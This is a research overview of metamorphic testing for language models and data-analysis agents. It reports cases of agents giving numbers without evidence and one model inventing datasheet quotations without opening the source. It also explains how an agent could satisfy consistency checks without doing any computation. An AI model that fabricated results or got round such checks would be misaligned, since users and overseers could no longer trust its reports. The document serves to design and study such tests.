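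*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, describes the testing tool and gives an example. GPT-4o read that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked to name features that glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", because the passage did not mention any. After the tool inserted extra spaces into the text, the model answered "cirque".

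In about 560,000 tests, the relations failed 18% of the time on average. The failure rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%.

The researchers then reviewed a sample of violations by hand to see how many were real errors. According to the results section, 62% of the 967 violations reviewed were true positives, meaning that the model had made a mistake, and the other 38% were false alarms. The paper's introduction gives the sample size as 937 and the rate as around 60%, and mistakenly puts the abbreviation for false positives next to the words "true positive". The researchers drew up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare types of violation count as much as common ones in this average.

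Bad rewordings were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, the tool was supposed to add a harmless spelling mistake to a question about the capital of Chile, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. A program that measures the similarity of two texts sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a longer sentence that meant the same thing. In the task about relationships, "son" and "successor" both correctly describe how Charles II was related to Charles I, but the test treated them as a contradiction.

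Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times. Of the false alarms caused by bad rewordings, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. Counting only violations that recurred in every run would therefore have removed many real errors and kept many of these false alarms. Numerical relations avoid most such false alarms because multiplying a column by 12 has only one possible meaning, whereas a reworded research question may ask for something slightly different.

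de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied eight versions of this test to seven open-weight models. One version left the problem unchanged. Others paraphrased it, reordered the facts, lengthened or shortened the text, or placed it in an academic or business setting. The last added a contrasting scenario, which the researchers describe as a stress test because it does not strictly preserve the meaning. It lowered the average score of every model.

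Qwen3-30B was the most stable model, with 79.6% of its answers counted as unchanged, compared with 69.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that larger models are more fragile. The larger gpt-oss model was stable in 64.5% of cases and the smaller one in only 27.0%. Hermes-4-405B was also more stable than Hermes-4-70B by this measure.

The study is too small to settle the question. It used only 19 problems and ran each version once per model, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes were probably rerun disagreement. It also measured how closely the text of each solution resembled a reference solution, without checking whether the final answer was right, and counted an answer as stable if this similarity changed by less than 0.05. An answer could therefore count as stable even if its final number changed, or as unstable if only the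 wording changed.

### Recent models

Most of these experiments used models that are now at least one generation old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) provides newer evidence. This benchmark from Google researchers has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants.

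On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The consistency requirement made a far greater difference for the weakest models. Across all 18, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

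These rates do not represent ordinary work, because the researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads a table through code may be more reliable than one that reads a chart from an image.

The benchmark is stricter than a test of agreement because Kelly and colleagues score answers against a key. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent but still fails. The five best models succeeded on every family when the scoring required only one success in four tries, so their failures were intermittent. Repeating a question has a good chance of exposing such errors even without a key.

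### When answers agree and are wrong

Agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct if wrong answers often agree too. Cho and colleagues had correct labels for their source questions, so they could compare each test result with the truth. The comparison is clearest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, because there are only three possible answers and they can be compared exactly. On this task, about 29% of the models' original answers were wrong, compared with about 28% among the tests the models passed and about 32% among the tests they failed.

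In this experiment, passing the check was almost no evidence that the original answer was right. Violations were often due to a mistake in the follow-up answer instead, which is unsurprising when the follow-up text contains deliberate typing errors. Paleka and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, who found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA. That benchmark consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, so models may well give the same false answer however a question is worded.

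Using a different model as a pseudo-oracle can miss errors, because models make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

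Different models also make similar errors in numerical forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers removed questions whose outcomes might have leaked into the training data.

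A short calculation shows how much this matters. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Averaging three independent forecasters reduces the variance to a third of σ², but with a correlation of 0.77 it falls only to 85% of σ². Three models correlated this strongly provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

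Language models tend to make the same mistakes, and better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. In one of its datasets, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often, and one pair of closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A matching figure from a second model is therefore weaker support for an agent's analysis than it looks.

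Disagreement, however, remains informative even when agreement barely is. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a tester asks each question five times. When the first answer is right, all four later answers match it 90% of the time. If all four match a wrong first answer only 30% of the time, full agreement raises the chance that the first answer is right from 80% to 92%. If they match a wrong first answer 80% of the time, full agreement raises that chance only to 82%, but any disagreement still raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 20% to 33%.

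A contradiction is even stronger evidence of error when the rule is exact. If a report says that more workers earn above $60,000 than above $50,000, we can reject it without assuming anything about error rates. However, if an agent calculates both shares from the household-income column instead of workers' earnings, both figures will be wrong but still satisfy the rule. Constraints between answers are better at catching figures that do not come from a single calculation than at catching a calculation that uses the wrong data.

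## Do data-analysis agents give the same answer when the table is rearranged?

Editing a table avoids the ambiguity of a reworded question, because the tester can prove that the answer should stay the same. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 2,340 tasks built on this idea.

The benchmark was built from 483 questions about spreadsheets and CSV files (tables stored as plain text), taken from two existing benchmarks, AIDABench-QA and DABench. One language model chose a suitable change for each question, a second edited the files with code, and a third checked the result alongside ordinary software. Ten human experts then voted on whether the changed tasks were valid. A task was kept only if at least 90% of its votes were in favor, and about 14% of the candidates were removed.

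In 1,135 of the tasks, the change should not affect the answer. In the other 1,205, the change removes or contradicts evidence the answer depends on, so the model should decline to answer or ask for clarification. Every model worked as an agent in a sandbox where it could run Python and shell commands.

### Changes that should not matter

Shi and colleagues used 12 answer-preserving changes and graded their difficulty from 0 to 3.

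| Change | Difficulty | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows | 0 | 102 |
| Reorder the columns | 0 | 69 |
| Rename a key column with an exact synonym | 0 | 96 |
| Add one similar-sounding column with a different meaning | 0 | 49 |
| Write values differently, such as 0.25 as "25%" | 1 | 84 |
| Convert units and update the label | 1 | 15 |
| Switch between one column per year and one row per year | 2 | 175 |
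| Split one CSV file into several linked files | 2 | 88 |
| Turn simple Excel headings into multi-level ones | 2 | 97 |
| Split or merge Excel sheets | 2 | 64 |
| Add two to five related but irrelevant columns | 3 | 232 |
| Add rows marked as not being real observations | 3 | 64 |

The main measure is a model's error rate on changed versions of the questions it answered correctly in their original form. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, averaging 9.1% across the two source benchmarks. Six models had rates between 10.6% and 16.8%, and the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a rate of 37.0%.

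A second measure is the loss of accuracy over all the original questions, including those the model never solved. On AIDABench-QA, Qwen3-30B-A3B failed on 34.9% of the changed versions but lost only 8.1 percentage points of accuracy, because it had solved few of the original questions.

Some of these failures would have happened without any change to the table. Shi and colleagues report no baseline of identical reruns, and their main measure starts from questions that a model solved once, so some of those successes may have been lucky. Suppose a model always solves three quarters of its tasks and solves each of the others 80% of the time. If it repeated the tasks it had solved, it would fail 4.2% of them on average. Real agents may be less stable. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations five times on 108 tasks, and between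 18% and 46% of the tasks changed score band across runs.

Comparing the changes with one another gives firmer evidence. Reordering rows or columns and renaming a column did little damage, while the changes at difficulty 3 caused failures 2.82 times as often as those at difficulty 0. Even if every failure at difficulty 0 were noise, the same amount of noise would explain only about a third of the failures at difficulty 3. (The comparison is rough, because each change suits different questions.)

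Rows marked as non-observations had the most harmful effect on all eight models. Splitting or merging sheets had the second most harmful effect on seven of them, although its size varied widely between models.

### Choosing a relation that an agent might break

Shuffling rows is the easiest test to set up, but a script that selects columns by name and adds up values will nearly always pass it. Adding a row marked for exclusion is a harder test, because the agent has to notice the label, understand it and leave the row out. Splitting the data across several sheets is also harder, because an agent that opens only the first sheet will miss part of the data.

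A plausible mistake must also be able to break the relation. The five-row table from earlier has a slope of 0.6. If we add a row labelled "Total", with x = 15 and y = 20, an agent that treats it as a sixth observation will report a slope of 1.28, so the test exposes the mistake. If the extra row is instead labelled "Average", with x = 3 and y = 4, it lies exactly on the fitted line, so the slope stays at 0.6 even if the agent wrongly includes it. The mistake would show only in the standard error, which would fall from 0.283 to 0.245.

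TrustDABench has rules to prevent such empty tests. The model that edits the table must calculate the answer an agent would get by using the added rows or columns, and reject the change if that answer matches the correct one. It must also reject a unit conversion if the units cancel out in the calculation. A person testing an agent can do the same by writing down the mistake a relation should catch and checking that the mistake would change the result.

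The more demanding changes to a table are harder to design correctly. If the label on an added row is unclear, it may be reasonable for the agent to include the row, and the mismatch between its answers will be a false alarm.

### When the answer must become a refusal

The remaining changes make a question unanswerable:

| Change | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Remove a necessary column, or ask about one that does not exist | 396 |
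| Blank out necessary values | 282 |
| Give two different columns the same heading | 208 |
| Add a conflicting value for the same fact | 148 |
| Remove evidence needed only at a later step of the analysis | 121 |
| Remove a necessary file | 32 |
| Remove sheet names or headings that give the values their meaning | 18 |

A language model graded the responses. A response earned 1 point if it refused or asked for clarification, gave the right reason and reported no concrete result. It earned half a point if it identified the problem but still offered a speculative answer, and zero otherwise. The refusal score is the average number of points per response, expressed as a percentage.

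| Model | Changed versions failed, where the answer should stay the same | Refusal score, where no answer is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.0% | 7.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the best refusal score but ranked sixth on the answer-preserving changes, so a tester cannot infer one ability from the other. Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal in about two thirds of the unanswerable tasks.

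The models did much better when information was missing than when the evidence conflicted. Across all eight models, the refusal score was 16.49% for missing information and 0.46% for the two types of conflict. In one conflict task, a ledger listed the same range hood model twice, with the same barcode range but launch quantities of 43 and 25. The total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which entry was right. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both entries and reported 1,176.

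GPT-5.5 found that two columns headed "Total Score" in a staff evaluation file differed in 399 rows. The software that read the file had automatically added ".1" to the second heading, and GPT-5.5 treated the column without the suffix as the real one. That choice could have been correct, but nothing in the file supported it.

Some models substituted other values for missing information. When the "Total Score" column was absent from the same file, a Gemini model averaged four other scores and reported the result, 3.16, as the mean total score. Asked to count the people who appeared in two lists, Qwen3.6 27B found that one list did not exist and answered 0. In about three quarters of the AIDABench-QA cases where a model should have refused but answered anyway, it did not warn the reader.

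A metamorphic relation can require the output to change from an answer to a refusal. The tester creates the follow-up input by removing data that the source answer requires. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, only that the remaining data cannot provide it.

This relation comes closer than the earlier ones to catching unsupported numbers. An agent can satisfy an invariance relation by repeating the same unsupported step in both runs. But if the tester deletes the earnings column and every copy of it, and the agent still reports a slope of $1,900, that figure cannot have come from earnings data in the table. The violation proves that the agent will report a number without the evidence for it, but not that the original figure was unsupported, because the agent may have used the column properly while it was there.

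Shi and colleagues found that warning models about possible problems in the data raised their refusal scores, especially for stronger models, but the scores remained low. A few lines of ordinary code can find conflicts such as duplicate headings or two rows with the same identifier. The eight models tested did not include GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Those two reported far fewer unsupported numbers than older agents in the study of 135 papers, so the newest agents may also refuse more often.

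### What a user without the answers would have seen

TrustDABench has an answer key, which the owner of a real dataset lacks. On answer-preserving changes, it counts a failure only when a correct answer becomes incorrect. A user without the key could therefore have detected every one of these failures by comparing the answers from before and after the change, but would not have known which answer was wrong.

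The benchmark's main measure leaves out questions that the model got wrong from the start, which are the ones a user most needs to find. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a tester makes one harmless change to each table and asks the question again. If 9% of the correct answers change (about six) and half of the wrong ones do (15), there are about 21 mismatched pairs, each with at least one wrong answer. The other 79 pairs match, but 15 of them are the same wrong answer twice. Matching answers would therefore be right 81% of the time, compared with 70% for all the original answers.

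Refusals are easier to check without an answer key, because any concrete answer to an unanswerable question is a violation. But the question must really be unanswerable. If the price column is deleted, for example, an agent can still legitimately calculate price by dividing revenue by quantity. The benchmark's panel of ten experts rejected about one in seven candidate changes, and someone without such a panel might let many of those through. If a model fails only 9% of valid tests, bad changes could produce as many false alarms as there are real failures.

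### Detecting wrong database queries

Agents usually retrieve data from a database with SQL, the standard language for database queries. A query can run without an error and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which customers placed orders in 2024. The model writes a query for rows where the order date equals "2024", but the database stores full dates such as "2024-01-15". The query returns no rows, and the user may conclude that there were no orders.

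Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing*, introduce a method called SQLHD, which looks for such errors without a correct query to compare against. It first tests whether the model has found the right data, then whether it has put the query together properly:

1. The model lists the tables and columns that the question requires.
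2. SQLHD changes the question or the database and asks for the list again, using eight relations. Six require the list to stay the same. For example, replacing "older than" with "younger than" should not affect which columns the model needs. The other two, which name a different entity or alter a table, require the list to change. Any violation counts as a sign of an error.
3. If this stage finds no violation, the model receives the question and its list, and writes the query.
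4. SQLHD changes the question again, using nine more relations, and runs the old and new queries. Adding "Show me" at the start should not affect the result, while replacing "greater than" with "not less than" should produce more rows.
5. A mismatch again counts as a sign of an error, and a person inspects it.

In one example, the model had to find the major and age of every student who does not own a cat. It wrote a query that returned 35 rows when the question began with "Show me", but wrote one that failed or returned nothing when those words were left out.

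The evaluation of SQLHD covered 20 combinations of model and dataset, using older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. Recall, the share of wrong queries that SQLHD caught, ranged from 82.18% to 98.27%. The claim in the paper's discussion that every recall figure is above 89% is incorrect. Precision, the share of flagged queries that were actually wrong, ranged from 54.55% to 72.41%. SQLHD therefore catches most wrong queries, but about 28% to 45% of its alarms are false.

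Some of the relations are doubtful, which may explain part of this. One removes a condition from the question and requires the list of columns to stay the same, but if a user asks for all workers instead of workers in Ohio, a correct list no longer needs the state column. Replacing "greater than $50,000" with "not less than $50,000" adds no rows if nobody earns exactly $50,000. The paper's suggested edit for narrowing a range changes "greater than" to "exceeds", which means the same thing.

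SQLHD makes about 12 model calls per question, which costs a few cents. Stopping early when the first few relations hold halves the number of calls with little loss of accuracy.

To reduce false alarms, Lin and colleagues' tool rewrites the question in several ways, runs all the resulting queries and flags the original only if most of the expected relations fail. For queries by CodeLlama, an older open model, the tool's F1 score was 0.805 on one benchmark and 0.944 on another. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the model the same question repeatedly, scored only about 0.36 and 0.34, because models tend to write nearly identical SQL each time.

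The high scores partly depend on how often the model is wrong. A detector that flagged every query would have an F1 score of 0.95 if 90% of the model's queries were wrong, but only 0.18 if 10% were. Results for a weak model are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a current one.

### The same facts in different databases

Designers can store the same facts in different sets of tables. One company might keep employees and contractors in a single table with a "type" column, while another uses two tables. The average pay of employees is the same in both, but a query on the single table has to filter out the contractors. Testers have used such differences since at least *MT-Teql* (2020), which changed both the wording of questions and the design of the database.

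Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, created ten equivalent databases for a social-media service and did a similar experiment for a retailer. For each domain, four models wrote queries to answer 15 questions on every version. Without an answer key, the researchers ran the queries and calculated how often two versions gave the same result.

| Model family | Agreement, social media | Agreement, retail |
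|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The retail questions were less ambiguous and the researchers used newer models for them, which probably explains the higher agreement. The mistakes resemble those that the marked rows exposed in spreadsheets. When one table combined live streams with other live content, Claude's query did not filter by type and returned about 2,000 extra records. Another query covered only creators who were also streamers and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

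Not every disagreement was an error. One question asked how many clips came from each live stream. Claude's query left out streams with no clips in one version and listed them with a count of zero in another. Either answer is defensible, and the mismatch showed that the question was unclear about whether to include those streams.

These models had one attempt per query and could not look at the data, so they sometimes searched for "clip" when the database contained "Clip". An agent that can inspect a few rows should avoid many such mistakes. Giving the models a diagram of the underlying facts and an explanation of the design helped, but the answers still disagreed in about 10% of the retail comparisons.

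Kanchinadam and colleagues suggest turning the experiment into a routine check. A system could build several equivalent databases, ask the model the same question about each, and flag any difference between the answers. The databases must contain identical information, because new data may change the correct answer. *EvoSchema* (2026) does not meet this requirement because it tests ten types of change that can occur as a database evolves.

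### Agents that change things

Some agents also act on their results, for example by deleting duplicate customer records or placing an order. For these agents, *ReliabilityBench* formalizes its comparison of end states as an action metamorphic relation, which pairs a change to the task description with the relationship that must then hold between the two end states.

One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database has one flight at $500 and another at $300. The tester can replace words with synonyms, reorder the requirements, write the date differently, add irrelevant details or include a correction partway through. The run must end with a confirmed reservation for Bob on the $300 flight, whatever the wording.

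Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 155 of 160 attempts (96.88%) with the original descriptions and 141 of 160 (88.12%) with the more heavily altered ones. The size of the drop matters less than the method, because the attempts covered only 20 tasks and the model is now several generations old.

The test can catch errors only in the parts of the end state it checks. In the flight task, it checks the passenger and status of the $300 reservation, so an agent that also left a hold on the $500 flight would pass. For an agent that edits data, a tester can compare the whole database after both runs, ignoring only details that should differ, such as timestamps. This comparison still misses errors that both runs share, such as deleting the same wrong records.

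## Can an agent satisfy the relations without computing anything?

An agent can pass many metamorphic tests with numbers it has made up. Suppose it never opens the five-row table used earlier, whose slope is 0.6, and reports an invented slope of 0.9. The tester then changes the table and asks for the slope again. To pass, the agent has to report the slope that the change would produce if 0.9 had been right.

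| Change to the table | Correct new slope | New slope that fits an invented 0.9 | What the agent has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows | 0.6 | 0.9 | Its first answer |
| Double every y | 1.2 | 1.8 | Its first answer and the change |
| Add x to every y | 1.6 | 1.9 | Its first answer and the change |
| Raise the last y by 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Its first answer, the change and the x values |
| Swap the first and last y values | −0.6 | −0.3 | Its first answer, the change, the x values and the two y values |

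### Derivable and data-dependent relations

An agent that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, however absurd the answer is. These tests catch an invented number only if the agent invents a different one the next time.

Doubling y is a derivable relation, meaning the second answer follows from the first and a description of the change. An agent that receives both requests in one conversation can report 1.8 without opening the table. Language models readily produce text that fits what came before, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

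Raising a single y value is a data-dependent relation. The slope's increase of 0.2 depends on the x column, so an agent that has not opened the table can get from 0.9 to 1.1 only by luck. An agent that had read the x column could still calculate the 0.2 and add it to an invented slope. Swapping the first and last y values prevents this, because the change in the slope, 0.4 × (2 − 5) = −1.2, also depends on those two values. The swap does not change the y column's total, mean or range, so a summary of the column does not reveal the new slope.

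A fixed script is easier to test than an agent because it doesn't receive the tester's request as input. A script that always prints 0.9 passes when the tester reorders the rows and fails when the tester doubles y, so a derivable relation is enough to expose a hard-coded result.

An agent can satisfy a partition relation without using the data if it answers all the questions together. For example, if it is asked for the total of y in the first two rows, the last three rows and the whole five-row table, it can invent 7 and 11 for the two parts and add them to get 18 for the whole. If three separate sessions each invent one total, the totals will probably not add up.

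### Designing tests that require the data

The simplest precaution is to run the follow-up in a fresh session with no access to the first session's files, logs or memory, so the agent can't derive the second answer from the first. But the same model may well invent the same number twice, so the tester also needs a follow-up that should change the answer. Separate sessions also introduce the disagreement that occurs when the same analysis is rerun, so the tester has to repeat the runs.

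The tester should also give the agent the altered table with the original question, without saying what changed. This rules out some relations, such as converting dollars to cents, because the new column label would reveal the conversion. A file name like "earnings_doubled.csv" can also reveal a change, as can a few values with odd cents in a column of round thousands.

A data-dependent change makes guessing harder, but the size of the change matters. Suppose the agent invents a new slope for the workers' table in each session, equally likely to fall anywhere between $1,000 and $2,500. With the $166 tolerance calculated earlier, it has about a 22% chance of matching a required slope well inside that range, and about a 1% chance of doing so under three different secret changes. But invented numbers may cluster around a plausible value. An agent that reports $1,900 every time will pass if the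 change should add only $100 to the slope, but fail if it should add $700.

For a regression slope, one test meets all these requirements. The tester makes up a column of numbers, calculates its slope against x, and secretly adds the column to y. The new slope must equal the old slope plus the slope of the made-up column, so the tester doesn't need to know the slope of the original data. In the five-row table, the numbers −2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 have a slope of 0.8, so the correct slope rises from 0.6 to 1.4, and an agent that first reported 0.9 would have to report 1.7 to pass.

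This test also catches an error that shuffling rows misses. If an agent uses household income instead of personal earnings, it will report the same slope after the tester alters only the earnings column. This violates the relation, even though the agent did a real calculation both times.

The table should be too large for the agent to estimate the answer by reading it. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, put whole tables in a prompt and had Claude Opus 4.6 classify new rows without running code. On tasks with two columns, its predictions agreed up to 91.6% of the time with simple methods based on the distance to known examples. Its accuracy fell as the researchers added columns, and with about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

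Awkward numbers also make it harder for an agent to pass without computing. Most of the models in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) made errors when they added two 20-digit numbers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run short Python scripts. This obstacle is shrinking, however. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extended thinking raised Gemini 3's accuracy on problems with unusually long numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, though it used 21 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A model that works through the arithmetic correctly in text has still computed the answer, so passing such a test is stronger evidence that the agent didn't guess than that it ran code.

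Finally, the agent should not be able to recall the answer from its training data. Researchers have studied how often models recall answers instead of calculating them, mainly using word problems and well-known tables.

### Changing the numbers in word problems

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, so models may have seen its answers in training. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built a dataset called GSM-Symbolic by writing 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found consistently lower accuracy on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

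Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. Once they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. For two models, they found no explanation except that the models were reproducing patterns learned in training. All 20 are small by current standards, but a changed problem should still be about as hard as the original, because otherwise a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with recall.

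In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in arithmetic problems but avoided large ones. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the changed version, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. The researchers started from problems that the open-weight model GPT-OSS had solved, so they measured every drop from 100%. On the GSM8K problems, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4. On two simpler sets, no model lost more than 3.4 points.

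The larger drops are probably overstated. Gemma4 solved only 81% of the original GSM8K sample and DeepSeek-R1 83%, so both models may also have failed some of these problems in their original form. The figure for GPT-OSS is more informative, although some of its original successes may have been lucky.

A stricter scoring rule can produce large drops even if the model isn't recalling answers. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turned the numbers in competition problems into variables and gave credit only if a model solved every version of a problem, up to five. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 93.4% to 76.7% on problems from a 2025 competition. But a model with an independent 93.4% chance of solving each version would solve all five only 71% of the time. The average over individual versions is a better guide to recall, and by that measure the model fell to 87.0%. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a much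 smaller model, fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on an easier competition.

Randomly chosen numbers can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched for the versions of each problem that were hardest for a model. Accuracy fell up to five times as much on these as on random versions, though the paper tested only older open-weight models.

For stronger models, the effect is now small. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% when it reasoned in words and from 97.2% to 95.5% when it wrote a program. Running code did not make the model more robust, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. GSM-Symbolic had been public for some time, so the model may have trained on the changed problems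 too.

Scores for other recent models vary more than their abilities probably do. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports GSM-Symbolic scores of 96.8% for GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.5% on versions with an extra clause that should make them harder. The smaller Claude model Kutakh tested also did far better on the same dataset. The instructions or the method of extracting answers may explain the low score. Gemini 3 scored 26.4% with minimal thinking and 78.2% with extended thinking. The evaluation covers only changed problems, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy any of these models lost because of the changes.

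Changing how a problem looks on the page can affect a model's accuracy more than changing its content. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 changes to the form of competition problems reduced average accuracy by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. All the models performed relatively well on substitutions that kept the problem's structure.

A test can detect recall only if the change to the problem also changes the correct answer. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of problems that keep the original answer, so the researchers don't have to work out new ones. But a model that recognises the source problem and recalls its answer will still be right. It is more informative to use both kinds of change, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does by rewording each problem in one version and changing its numbers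 in another. Gemini's answer often stayed the same in over 95% of the reworded problems but typically in under 10% of those with new numbers, which is the expected pattern if the model is working from the text.

### Tables that models remember

Recall is a more serious problem with famous datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for it by withholding every example of one category. The iris dataset, for instance, records the measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They showed the model all the labelled flowers from two species and asked it to label those from the third. A method that learns only from the examples can't produce the missing label, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the withheld rows almost perfectly for iris and a breast cancer dataset, and got many right for datasets on wine and bank customers.

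The model must have used something other than the labels it was shown. It could have memorized individual rows, but general knowledge that a third iris species exists might be enough when some flowers are unlike the examples.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tried to separate these kinds of knowledge. They made four versions of each of eight public datasets:

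- The real version keeps the original rows.
- The resampled version draws each column's values independently, which preserves how common each value is but breaks the links between columns.
- The swapped version consistently replaces each value with another from the same column.
- The disguised version replaces column names and categories with codes.

Models then had to fill in missing cells or pick out a genuine row from five options. The researchers treated accuracy significantly above chance on the real version as evidence that a model had seen the data before. All six models in their final tally met this standard for the Titanic passenger list and the Adult census dataset. Five met it for a credit dataset, and four for iris. None did for the other four public datasets or for a synthetic one. On the Titanic data, accuracy stayed fairly high on the resampled version but fell substantially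 on the swapped and disguised ones.

Beating chance is a low standard, because a model can do it on some questions with common sense, such as knowing that a husband in a census table is probably male. The test can also miss exposure, so Silvestri and colleagues warn that a negative result never shows that a model has not seen a dataset. An older method, which asked models to reproduce rows of the Adult dataset word for word, found no sign of exposure.

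Disguised and resampled tables are also useful for testing agents. If an agent receives a Titanic table with each column shuffled and still reports that first-class passengers survived far more often than third-class ones, its answer came from memory. Disguising the columns can remove information the agent needs, so it is often better to keep the headings and reverse or swap the values.

A private table is safer but does not rule out recall. The agent can't have memorised the 2,000 workers, but economists have published many estimates of how earnings rise with schooling, and it could take a believable slope from any of them. The secret change to y guards against this because no published estimate will change with it.

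### A right answer from an unopened document

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found a model that gave correct values without reading the source. In work for the chipmaker Infineon, they were choosing models for a service that extracts specifications from electronic component datasheets. They checked each extracted value against the datasheet, and a Qwen model passed every check. Its log contained no tool calls, so it had never opened a datasheet. A setting meant to enforce its answer format had accidentally stopped it from using tools, and it had filled in the values and invented quotations from the source.

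The values may have come from training data, since the datasheets are public. But a later code review found that the prompts had included graded answers during development, so the model may have copied some of the values from there. Ye and Lin fixed both faults and reran their main experiments.

They also built a detector that reads the log of tool calls and ignores the extracted value. It applies two rules to runs that gave an acceptable answer:

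1. Flag the run if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet.
2. Flag the run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched its full text or extracted a table, which are the tools it would need for a second look.

To test the detector, the researchers made two faulty runs for each of 25 claims. They withheld the navigation tools in one and the checking tools in the other, and fixed the answer at an acceptable value. The detector caught all 50, but the researchers acknowledge that this was guaranteed "by construction", because the planted faults removed exactly the tools that the detector's rules check for. It raised no flags on 207 ordinary runs, but these covered only 25 claims, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per claim.

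In a harder test, the tools still worked but returned either blank text or a different component's datasheet. In 100 such runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents gave only eight answers, all wrong. Six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said, which the two rules can't detect because the agent used its tools normally. The other two came from memory, and Ye and Lin conclude that two cases are too few to judge how often this happens or how often their checks would catch it.

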